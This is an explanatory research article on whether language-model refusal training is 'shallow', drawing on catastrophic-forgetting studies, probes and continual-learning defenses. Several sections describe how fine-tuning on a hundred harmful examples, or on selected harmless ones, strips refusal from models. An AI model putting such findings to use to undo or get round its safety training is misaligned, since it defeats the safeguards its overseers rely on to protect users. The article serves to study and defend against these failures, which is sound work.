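# What catastrophic forgetting research shows about whether safety training is shallow

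## Forgetting, refusal training and the meanings of "shallow"

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network trains on a new task and becomes much worse at an earlier one. Researchers modeling human memory with small networks described it at the end of the 1980s, and others have since found it in image classifiers, reinforcement learning and large language models. It is a central problem in continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones.

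Networks often retain more of an old task than their test scores show. A network can fail every question on the task and still retain much of what it learned, so that a little retraining restores its performance. Some AI safety researchers think that training a language model to refuse harmful requests similarly suppresses the harmful behavior but leaves in place whatever produced it. Researchers usually call such training "shallow", a word that can mean at least five different things in this literature.

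### Training in stages

Developers train large language models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes stages that each start from the checkpoint (the saved weights) of the previous one. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, about 22 trillion tokens for some of the K2-Horizon models. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

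*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared checkpoints from different training stages in several model families. It found that base models refused almost nothing, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably and also turned down harmless requests more often. Instruction tuning means further training on example prompts with good replies, and the simplest kind of refusal training includes refusals among those examples. Each training step raises the probability of every token in the example reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it, so a model trained on enough harmful prompts paired with refusals starts to produce refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when such pairs make up about 5% of the training data, that is enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

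Many developers add a training step that uses comparisons between replies. In the data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from NVIDIA, each prompt comes with two replies. A safe reply is preferred to an unsafe one if the prompt is harmful, and an ordinary safe answer is preferred to a needless refusal if the prompt is harmless. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which a separate reward model learns from such pairs to score replies, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and reinforcement learning and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

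Customers then train the model again on their own data, for their own purposes. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as a continual learning problem with two tasks. The first is safety training, which changes the base model's weights from θ₀ to θ_safe, and the second is the customer's fine-tuning, which changes them from θ_safe to θ*. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the error on the customer's data, so the error on the safety examples can rise a lot without anyone intending it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also stresses that even innocuous data can do this damage.

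The training stages are less distinct in practice than in descriptions of them. Developers usually mix refusal examples with ordinary instructions, so there may be no point at which a model has learned to follow instructions but not yet to refuse. Some developers also start safety training earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) puts structured safety examples between pretraining and instruction tuning, so a model trained this way has no clear "before" and "after" for safety.

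### The first experiments

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add. According to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989), the network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Twelve input units encoded each of the two digits, and the other four encoded the operation.

McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on the seventeen sums from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9 until it made no errors. Then they trained it on the corresponding seventeen sums with a two in them, and kept testing it on the ones. A single pass through the twos cut the score on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second pass cut it to 30%. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the score fell to 20% within five passes, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. The same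 kind of network learned all the sums when it saw them in random order, so the forgetting was not due to its size.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found much the same in networks that studied items one after another and then had to tell studied items from new ones. The networks quickly forgot what they had learned well, and further study did not steadily improve their ability to tell old from new and sometimes made it worse. He tried several variants, including one that began with memories already in place, but none solved the problem.

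French argues that such networks forget because they store everything in one set of weights. This also makes them useful, because it lets them generalize to examples they have not seen. But changing the weights to fit a new sum also alters the answers to old ones.

Hetherington and Seidenberg suspected that the network had forgotten less than it appeared to. They rebuilt it and reproduced the collapse, with correct answers on the ones falling from sixteen out of sixteen to an average of 2.8 after five passes through the twos. Then they measured savings, the reduction in training needed to relearn something, which Ebbinghaus had used to study human memory a century earlier. If the network had retained nothing of the ones, it should relearn them no faster than it learned new sums, so they retrained it on the ones mixed with the threes, which it had never seen.

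After five passes, the score on the ones had risen from 12.5% to 97.5%, but the network performed about as well on the threes over the same five passes, so the quick recovery alone doesn't show savings. The comparison between the two sets does. Over the first 25 passes, the ones produced significantly fewer errors than the threes, and neither set was easier for a fresh network that learned both from the start. The threes served as what later work would call a never-trained control.

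French calls forgetting of this quickly reversible sort "shallow", and adds that later work found catastrophic forgetting that was not.

### Hidden or gone

We can think of a network as having two parts. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the last layer, called the readout, turns those numbers into an answer. A feature is a usable pattern in the representation.

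A network could sort photographs into cats and dogs using two features, with cats represented as (2, 0) and dogs as (0, 2). The readout subtracts the second number from the first and outputs "cat" if the result is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Cats score 2 and dogs score −2, so all are classified correctly. If training on another task changes only the readout, so that it also subtracts 3, cats score −1 and dogs score −5, and the network labels everything "dog". Accuracy on cats falls from 100% to zero even though the features have not changed.

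This is suppression, in which a behavior stops appearing but the features that support it remain. A linear probe can detect it. The experimenter freezes the network, ignores its readout and trains a new linear classifier on the representations, using labeled examples. Here the probe would tell cats from dogs perfectly. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) defines representation forgetting as the accuracy of the best such probe before the new task minus the accuracy of the best one after it. In the example both accuracies are 100%, so representation forgetting is zero.

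The distinction would be erased if the new training changed the earlier layers so that every photograph, cat or dog, produced (1, 1). No readout could then tell the animals apart, so a probe would do no better than chance and representation forgetting would be 50 points. The network would have to relearn the distinction about as slowly as a network that had never learned it.

Davari and colleagues point to a case that only appears to fall between the two. If the readout stays the same but the two features are swapped, so that a cat produces (0, 2), every answer is wrong and the representation has changed completely. Yet nothing is lost, since a probe would recover the distinction at once. A changed representation therefore doesn't prove erasure.

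Real networks can show both suppression and erasure in a single training run. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on facts about invented people, then on facts about new ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly eroded. During the collapse, the old representations all moved together in one direction. This shared movement favored the new answers in every case, much like the extra −3 in the cat example, and subtracting it eliminated the collapse. The later erosion came from small changes particular to each fact, which did not reverse. Measuring accuracy only once, at the wrong moment, would not have distinguished the collapse from the erosion.

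### Two cases, and recognition

In a language model, the behavior at risk of being forgotten can be either refusal or harmful compliance, which means answering a harmful request.

The first case is refusal training, in which developers take a base model that would comply with harmful requests and train it to refuse. If harmful compliance survives this training, somebody may find a way to bring it out. A strict test of whether it survives needs a comparison model that never learned whatever the harmful answer requires.

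In the second case, a customer fine-tunes a model that already refuses, and the question is whether it still refuses afterward. Here we want the earlier behavior to survive, and the model needed for comparison, a base model that never had refusal training, is much easier to find.

A single experiment can bear on both, which is one reason people confuse them. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models that refused more than 90% of harmful test requests. After training on a hundred harmful examples, the models refused almost none. This could mean that compliance was already present and took little training to bring out, or that refusal was easy to remove, which leaves open whether the fine-tuning erased it or suppressed it. If about ten examples can then restore refusal, suppression is more plausible, but that result is evidence about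 refusal and tells us little about harmful compliance.

A reply that lacks a refusal is not always harmful compliance. Compliance is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, and this rate depends on how the replies are scored. Lee and colleagues scored replies to harmful prompts with both a refusal detector and a classifier for unsafe content. The two methods gave conflicting results for 9,653 of 91,090 replies. In 92% of those cases, the detector found no refusal but the classifier rated the reply safe.

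Another question is whether a model recognizes harm at all, meaning that its activations, the numbers passing through its layers, differ between harmful and harmless requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to answer them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, the clusters tracked what the model was about to do. The researchers also pushed the activations of harmless requests along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction, then had the model answer whether the request could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction mostly did not, though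 it did produce refusals in ordinary use.

The ability to recognize harmful requests is also hard to remove. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its recognition of them. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the same for three code-writing models. After harmful fine-tuning had broken refusal, probes still separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly.

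Most of a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is there before safety training. Lee and colleagues scored probes by the chance that they rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes on three base models with no safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944, and probes on the aligned models built from them scored 0.946 to 0.976. A model that still recognizes harmful requests after an attack therefore hasn't necessarily kept its safety training. The result is equally compatible with refusal having been erased or suppressed.

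### Five senses of "shallow"

In one sense, safety training is shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the model's later predictions close to those of the base model. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this from how language models continue text. A base model given the first few words of a refusal tends to continue refusing, so training has little to correct at later positions and mainly changes the start. The trained model keeps the base model's ability to continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

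Another sense of "shallow" concerns where in the network refusal is located. Earlier studies that Lee and colleagues summarize traced it to a contiguous band of middle layers, or to a single direction in the activations. In this sense, "shallow" means confined to part of the network, not necessarily to the layers nearest the input or output. How confined refusal is may also depend on the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) set out to test this by training the same base models in three ways on matched data and comparing the components that implement refusal.

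The word can also describe the size of the change in the weights, the difference between θ_safe and θ₀. Size is ambiguous, because a change can be small in total, or large but confined to a few independent directions. Either way, it is a poor guide to behavior. French, for example, describes "weight cliffs", where a small change to the weights destroys what a network had learned.

Most of the practical worry is that safety training is shallow in the sense that a few examples or a few training steps can undo it. A hundred harmful examples is not many, but "few" has to be judged against some standard, as the 1989 results on sums containing threes showed. French used "shallow" to describe the forgetting rather than the training, which reverses its implication. An attack that caused shallow forgetting of refusal would be comparatively reassuring, because refusal would come back quickly.

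Finally, safety training can be narrow. A model may refuse a plain request in English but answer it in another language, under an elaborate pretext, or when the user works up to it over several turns. Developers respond by widening the training data, and *Safety Mid-Training* mentions datasets built for adversarial prompts and for long conversations. Tests can be narrow too, and *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that a low attack success rate on one set of prompts does not certify that a model is robust in general.

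A model can be shallow in one of these senses and not in another. Training that taught a model to refuse in forty languages and to break off a harmful answer halfway through would be neither narrow nor confined to the opening words, but training on a hundred examples might still remove those behaviors. Conversely, a model that refuses only in English could be very hard to talk or train out of refusing. Even knowing precisely where refusal is located can mislead. In one 32-layer Llama model, Lee and colleagues froze the 18 layers their measurements had linked to refusal, but training on a hundred harmful examples still eliminated it through the layers above.

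## The argument from forgetting to safety training, and whether losing refusal is forgetting at all

Researchers who call safety training shallow often reason by analogy with catastrophic forgetting. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A network that loses a task through later training usually keeps the features that supported the task.
2. Refusal training is later training of this kind. A model picks up in pretraining whatever it needs to answer harmful requests, and learns to refuse them afterward.
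3. So a model that refuses has probably kept what it needs for harmful compliance.

The conclusion is only probable, because the evidence for "usually" comes from other networks that lost other tasks. It also covers only harmful compliance, but most of the experiments that test the analogy measure whether refusal survives later fine-tuning.

### Versions of the argument

In his LessWrong post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Stephen Casper argues that fine-tuning has no strong tendency to make a model forget what it knows, because it rewards or corrects the model's outputs. Harmful abilities might still fade from disuse, but he thinks they mostly don't. He cites five papers as evidence that large pretrained language models resist forgetting, and two more in which researchers extracted abilities the fine-tuning had not involved. From studies of models' internals,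 he concludes that fine-tuning resembles "learning a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms". He sees jailbreaks, and attacks that undo safety training with as few as ten examples, as symptoms of this. He would like models to forget more, and suggests running some continual-learning methods in reverse.

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites one of his five papers, Luo and colleagues (2023), for nearly the opposite point, that large language models are susceptible to catastrophic forgetting, and more so as they grow. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as forgetting. Even if models do resist forgetting, that doesn't quite establish the first premise. A model that still performs an old task has kept the features for it, but that tells us little about whether a model whose performance has collapsed has kept them too.

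Ji and colleagues call their more quantitative version elasticity. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* summarizes it, each dataset a model has trained on pulls it back toward that dataset's distribution. The pull grows with the size of the dataset and with the change in how far the model's predictions diverge from it. Pretraining data outweighs alignment data by orders of magnitude, so models should resist alignment at first and rebound from it later. Unlike Casper's version, this one predicts the direction of change, with fine-tuning on unrelated data moving a model back toward the base model.

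*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal training as routing. Pretraining gives a model representations of harmful content, and alignment teaches it to map those representations to a refusal instead of an answer. If this is right, refusal training would not need to change those representations much.

These versions differ in what they expect to survive. Casper separates facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, from tendencies, such as dishonesty. Harmful compliance involves both, since the model has to know an answer and be disposed to give it. The analogy with forgetting is fairly good for the facts, because nothing in a refusal contradicts them, but much weaker for the disposition. When McCloskey and Cohen's network learned its twos sums, it never saw the ones sums it had learned before, so the damage to those was a side effect. Refusal training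 shows the model the harmful requests themselves, paired with a new response, which is like teaching the network that 1+1 is 5. Evidence about whether a network keeps its old features when training leaves out the old examples doesn't settle whether it keeps them when training gives those examples new answers.

### What would count as evidence

A result supports suppression over erasure only if it is likelier under suppression than under erasure. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

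odds afterward = odds before × P(result if suppressed) / P(result if erased)

A successful linear probe on a model that refuses can be very weak evidence that refusal training suppressed harmful compliance rather than erasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two explanations start out equally likely and that the probe would succeed 95% of the time under suppression. It might still succeed 90% of the time under erasure, because a model needs much of the same information just to understand English. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a successful probe raises the probability of suppression from 50% to only about 51%.

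If the probe would succeed only 10% of the time under erasure, the same success would move the probability to about 90%. The success rate under erasure is the figure that matters and the one experiments most often leave unmeasured. A never-trained control, like the threes in the 1989 experiment, helps to estimate it.

A test that nearly always succeeds is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. In the first example, the probe would fail 5% of the time under suppression and 10% of the time under erasure, so a failure would lower the probability of suppression to one in three.

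Adding more weak results helps less than one might expect. Ten independent successes, each with probability 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.90 under the other, would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to about 63%. But probes that all succeed because the model understands English are not independent, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

### Forgetting as interference

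The second premise treats refusal training as one more task in a sequence. If that is right, fine-tuning a model on something else should make it lose refusal as it would any earlier task. This loss is usually explained as interference between tasks that share weights.

We can write down how much damage to expect. The gradient of a task's error, g, is the direction in which changing the weights raises the error fastest. A training step on the new task moves the weights by −η g_new, where η is the learning rate. To a good approximation, the old task's error then changes by

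−η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

where H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the old task's error curves around the current weights. The first term is conflict. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the old error rises. The second term is curvature, and it can do damage without any conflict. A model that has fully learned the old task sits at a minimum of its error, where g_old is close to zero, so at the outset curvature is nearly all there is.

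Ung and colleagues use this to show that, near such a minimum, the error on the old task rises by at most about ½ρd², where ρ is the largest curvature in any direction and d is the distance the weights have moved. If d is 0.1, the error can rise by about 0.01 when ρ is 2 and by about 1 when ρ is 200. Tasks with sharp minima should therefore be easier to forget.

Their experiment predates most of the work on this question and did not involve refusal. They used the base version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) because a chat model's refusals would have complicated the measurements. They paired three capability tasks with three safety tasks and trained the model on one task and then the other, in both orders. The capability tasks were grade-school science and two sets of commonsense questions. The safety tasks were labeling statements about demographic groups as toxic or not, answering questions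 designed to expose social bias, and responding well when a user objects to something unsafe.

In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task than when it was the capability task. The average loss, calculated from their results, was about 18 points for safety tasks and 4 for capability tasks. Accuracy on the bias questions fell from about 98% to 55% after training on science questions, whereas science accuracy fell by one point when the order was reversed. Two of the three safety tasks did end in sharper minima than the capability tasks, and across the tasks curvature accounted for most of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.85).

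Some of that gap comes from the choice of tasks, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that safety is especially easy to forget. Accuracy on the harder commonsense set, which has yes-or-no answers, started at only about 61%, so it could fall at most 11 points before reaching chance. The three largest losses also occurred when the old and new tasks shared an answer format. Training on yes-or-no commonsense questions lowered accuracy on toxicity labeling, another two-way choice, to 53%, while training on multiple-choice questions lowered it by only 4 to 7 points. Accuracy on the bias questions, which are answered by letter, fell most after training on other tasks answered by letter. Perhaps the new training changed how the model picked its answer but not how it judged the content. That would be suppression, but these accuracy scores can't confirm it.

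Ung and colleagues then found that retraining the models on 5% of the original safety data nearly restored their performance on the safety task. How strongly this suggests that the models had retained the task depends on how well a base model that had never seen it would perform after training on the same 5%.

### Continual-learning defenses

If losing refusal is forgetting, methods that prevent forgetting should also preserve refusal. Alssum and colleagues tested six such methods. They first trained Llama 2 on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that looked harmful, and then fine-tuned it on grade-school math, movie-review sentiment or code.

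Plain fine-tuning on the math problems brought the attack success rate to 66.0%. Fine-tuning with dark experience replay, the best method overall, brought it to 0.5%. This method stores a small set of safety examples, here 250, with the safe model's output scores on them, and penalizes the model during fine-tuning for departing from those scores. With replay, the model solved slightly fewer of the math problems, 22.0% instead of 24.8%. For code, the attack success rate was 46.4% after plain fine-tuning and 0.5% with replay.

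Elastic weight consolidation, a standard continual-learning method, did much worse. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalizes changes in proportion, adding a term (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ_safe)² for every weight, where Fᵢ is the estimated importance. After the math training, attack success was still 44.8%. The penalty was not simply too weak, at least on code, where it more than halved the model's score on the task. Learning without forgetting, which also uses no stored safety examples, held attack success to 2.7% on math. It keeps the model's last hidden states on the customer's own data close to what they were before training.

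So some continual-learning methods do preserve refusal. But this is weak evidence that losing refusal is forgetting, close to the 0.95-against-0.90 case. If fine-tuning had instead taught the model a new habit of complying, holding its outputs on harmful prompts to their old values would block that habit just as well. Another of the methods, A-GEM, removes from each update whatever part conflicts with the gradient on stored safety examples, and it cut attack success on math to 0.9%. An update that teaches compliance would conflict with that gradient too, so A-GEM would work in either case.

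The methods' results diverged when Alssum and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the customer's data. They note that this is no longer only forgetting, because the new data contradicts the old. With one example in ten harmful, attack success on math rose to 16.6% under A-GEM, against 2.3% under dark experience replay. With two in ten, it reached 55.6% under learning without forgetting. Methods that preserved refusal when the new data merely left it out could fail when the data contradicted it, which is a reason to doubt that findings about one case apply to the other. Refusal training is also a case of contradiction, because it trains the model to refuse harmful requests it would previously have complied with.

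"Replay" also covers two quite different training objectives, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) showed by testing them separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama 3 models on code, German news summaries and science questions in turn. Alongside each task, the models saw the same 500 safety examples under different objectives. One objective trained the model on supplied responses, mostly refusals. The other, as in dark experience replay, only trained the model to match the outputs it gave before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Harmful answered" is the attack success rate, and "harmless refused" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests the model refused.

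| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks + supplied responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks + original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks + both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

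Mistral answered 52% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 1% after training on supplied responses. This drop reflects new safety training rather than retention, because the original model answered many of the requests that the trained model refused. The training also brought a large rise in needless refusals. Only holding a model to its original outputs is retention in the strict sense. Under that method, both models stayed close to their original behavior, keeping both the good and the bad parts of it.

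The drop in Llama's needless refusals, from 72.4% to 11.1% with no safety examples in training, is harder to interpret. It fits a general shift toward compliance. Needless refusals also fell by more than harmful answers rose, as one would expect if the model's threshold for refusing had moved and borderline requests crossed it first. But a model that was forgetting how to refuse would also refuse less of everything.

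Task order had a large effect, as it does in ordinary forgetting. Llama's attack success rate was 10.4% after the science questions when they came first, but ended at 47.7% on average when they came last. In all four runs that ended with code, attack success fell during the final stage, by as much as 15 points, although the code contained no safety data. If refusal was returning by itself, that would be hard to reconcile with erasure and would resemble the partial recovery that Palit and colleagues saw in their transformer. But attack success could also have fallen because a model just trained on thousands of code examples may give useless replies to harmful requests, and a judge would not count those replies as harmful.

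### Which examples do the damage

Gradient conflict is a popular explanation for why training on harmless data breaks refusal. On this view, a few examples in the dataset happen to have gradients that oppose refusal, and removing them should protect the model.

Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The versions were the standard model, one trained on 256 extra safety examples and one trained on 10,000. Before fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time on the standard version and never on the other two. The researchers ranked the Alpaca examples by conflict, using two published methods, and fine-tuned the models on the 100 lowest-ranked examples or on 100 random ones. One method ranks an example by how closely its gradient resembles the gradient from openly harmful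 data.

Random examples raised attack success to between 63% and 83%, and low-conflict examples raised it to between 53% and 71%. Guo and colleagues call the damage comparable and conclude that conflict is not the primary cause. "Comparable" overstates the similarity, since for one version of the model the rates were 83% with random examples and 54% with low-conflict ones. Their more careful statement, that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but is not necessary for it, fits the results better. In one of the six comparisons, the low-conflict examples did slightly more harm than the random ones.

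The formula above suggests that losing refusal could still be forgetting despite this result, because low conflict removes only the first term. Moving the weights far enough in a sharply curved direction will still damage the old task, and Guo and colleagues' own explanation is about curvature. The ranking is also based on how each example looked before training. Once the weights drift, the refusal gradient is no longer near zero, and examples that were harmless at the start can begin to conflict with it. A-GEM, which checks for conflict throughout training, did protect refusal, though on an older model and with a gentler training method.

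Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Those gradients shrink when the model gives refusals a high probability and grow when it stops doing so. The fall in curvature after safety training and the rise after refusal collapses may therefore partly reflect how probable refusals are, rather than what causes the collapse.

The training method also matters. When Guo and colleagues updated all of the standard Llama's weights on the 100 random examples, the model lost refusal, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. When they used the same amount of data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, attack success was 2.4%. Qwen 2.5 is better evidence of a loss specific to safety, because full training raised its attack success from 7.3% to 63.6% while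 its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* found that the choice of examples mattered a good deal, but it ranked them by the size of their gradients rather than the direction. Its experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another set of harmless instructions. Attack success rose from 2–3% to 15–18% with the largest-gradient examples, 10–13% with random ones and only 5–6% with those whose gradients were mid-sized. The large gradients mostly came from tasks with very short answers, which clashed with the models' wordy style, so the format of these examples seems to have made them harmful.

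The same experiments offer some support for elasticity. Llama ended closer to its pretrained version after training on large-gradient examples than after training on medium-gradient ones (a divergence of 0.51 against 0.68), and further from its aligned version (0.14 against 0.06). Qwen showed the same pattern. Random damage alone wouldn't be expected to move a model toward its base version. But any example that requires a large departure from the aligned model's style might also favor the base model's plainer style, so these distances don't show that a stored tendency to comply was returning.

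### Learning to comply

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents the best evidence that losing refusal can be something other than forgetting. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained models to answer harmless requests that the models had been inclined to refuse. A content filter flagged none of the training examples, yet the models also became more likely to answer harmful requests that they never saw in training.

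A separate language model scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. On one benchmark of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 averaged 2.82 after this training, 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful examples. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

Interference from unrelated learning doesn't explain this well, since ordinary data from the same source did almost no damage. The models seem to have learned roughly to "answer requests like this" and generalized it too far. In the arithmetic network, by contrast, the errors on the ones problems were a side effect of learning something else. Wang and colleagues add that the trained Llama refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, against 3.0% before, and conclude that the change was specific to safety. That comparison is weak because the model had almost no refusals of ordinary requests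 to lose.

Their result doesn't show that every loss of refusal is new learning. Refusal collapsed in Guo and colleagues' models after training on ordinary instructions, most of which an aligned model would have answered anyway. Drift and curvature remain plausible explanations in that case. Forgetting and new learning probably both occur, in proportions that depend on the data and the training method. The attack success rate alone can't distinguish them, because both raise it.

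When a model gives a detailed harmful answer after training on a hundred harmless examples, the substance of the answer can't have come from those examples. The model must have kept the knowledge, or enough harmless knowledge to work the answer out. This result is therefore much more likely if refusal training suppressed the knowledge than if it erased it. But Wang and colleagues show that a model can learn the disposition to answer from harmless examples and carry it over to harmful requests, so that disposition could return even if refusal training had erased it completely.

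## Linear probes in continual learning: what survives, and compared with what

A network that scores low on an old task may have lost the features it used for that task, or it may still have them but no longer use them. Continual-learning researchers usually investigate this with linear probes, which train a new linear readout on the network's existing features. In early studies, networks that did badly on an old task could do it almost as well as before with a new readout, which strongly suggested that the features had survived. But a network also learns features from its other training, so the features the probe relies on might not be left over from the old task.

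### What a probe measures

Davari and colleagues train one probe on the old task's training images before the network learns the new task and another afterward, and score both on the old task's test images. Representation forgetting, the drop from the first score to the second, is then:

T(W_a f_a(X), Y) − T(W_b f_b(X), Y)

Here f_a and f_b are the frozen network before and after the new task, W_a and W_b are the best linear classifiers for f_a and f_b, X and Y are the old task's images and labels, and T is accuracy on the test images.

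Each probe learns from the old task's labels, often thousands of them. A high score therefore shows that a linear boundary can separate the classes, but not that the network could still find that boundary without those labels, or that training on the old task made the classes separable. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which contrasts fast changes in behavior with slow drift in features, uses a stricter test. It trains the probe only on rules that the new training kept, then tests it on the rules that the new training deleted.

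### The evidence for survival

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each. They trained networks of three designs on one task and then the other, with a separate readout for each task. Then they trained a linear model to recognize the first five classes from the internal activations of the network that had forgotten them, where guessing would score 20%.

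| Network | Before the second task | After the second task | Linear model on the forgotten network | Linear model on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

For ResNet and VGG, the linear model came within about a percentage point of the network's original accuracy. The untrained networks in the last column are a control. A network has far more activations than a CIFAR image has pixels, and spreading images over that many dimensions can make them separable even when the weights are random. The untrained networks scored well above chance but far below the networks that had forgotten the task, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the recovery.

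The networks that forgot the first task may have learned features from the second task's five kinds of photograph that also happen to separate the first five, and the control doesn't rule this out. Ruling it out would require a network trained only on the second task, which the comparison doesn't include.

Two other results from Ramasesh and colleagues make the explanation more plausible. Before forgetting, the linear model relied mostly on the last layers, but afterward it drew on earlier ones, which tend to hold more general features. They also trained a ResNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data) on the first task, 90 on the second and 90 on the first again. It ended up better at the first task than a ResNet trained only on that task for all 270 epochs, so it had apparently learned something from the second task that was useful for the first.

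Davari and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with a probe on each block of layers. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on the last block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Probe accuracy on the earlier blocks changed by little more than a percentage point, and improved on two of them. Yet the last block's representations had changed a lot. Ramasesh and colleagues had measured a similarity of only 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, between its representations before and after the second task.

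The gap was wider in a sequence of ten tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe at the end of the sequence still scored 64.8%. A network four times as wide had almost the same final accuracy, 21.2%, but a probe on it reached 70.5%, so its features were better. Davari and colleagues concluded that in many commonly studied cases, networks forget without losing critical information about the task.

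Some of their results are hard to explain if a probe measures memory. In one version, they trained the network to give images of the same class similar representations. Probe accuracy on the first task dropped at first and later rose, although the network never saw that task's images again, so the later tasks must have improved the features. In another version, the network saw each example only once and scored 18.6% on the first task just after training on it. Nine tasks later, a probe scored 39.8% on that task. At least some of that improvement probably came from the later tasks or from the probe's own training.

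*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that a linear correction to the features restored most of the accuracy on an old task, but that recovery was incomplete for every training method except Learning without Forgetting.

### Shallow and deep forgetting

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, use "shallow forgetting" for the drop in a network's own accuracy and "deep forgetting" for the drop in a probe's accuracy. Deep forgetting is the same quantity as representation forgetting. Their use of "shallow" is close to French's, but their formula for shallow forgetting includes the whole drop at the output, even any part a probe could not recover.

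The difference between the drop in output accuracy and the drop in probe accuracy depends heavily on the readout. In one experiment, Lanzillotta and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into four tasks, passed the features through a narrow layer and mixed 5% of the old data into later training. When a single readout had to choose among all the classes so far, output accuracy on old tasks fell by 52 points and probe accuracy by 26. When each task had its own readout, the drops were 18 and 15 points, so there was much less hidden knowledge.

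A shared readout can fail simply because it gives newly learned categories higher scores than old ones. *Learn or Recall?* (2023) describes this in pretrained language models that learned to classify users' requests in a series of tasks. The models' accuracy on old tasks fell nearly to zero, while probes on the same features continued to do well. The probes may have been reading features that the models already had from pretraining, before the first task.

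Replay needs far fewer stored examples to protect features than to protect the readout. Lanzillotta and colleagues explain this through neural collapse, the tendency of long training to pull the representations of each class's training examples toward a single point. The representations cluster more tightly when there are fewer examples.

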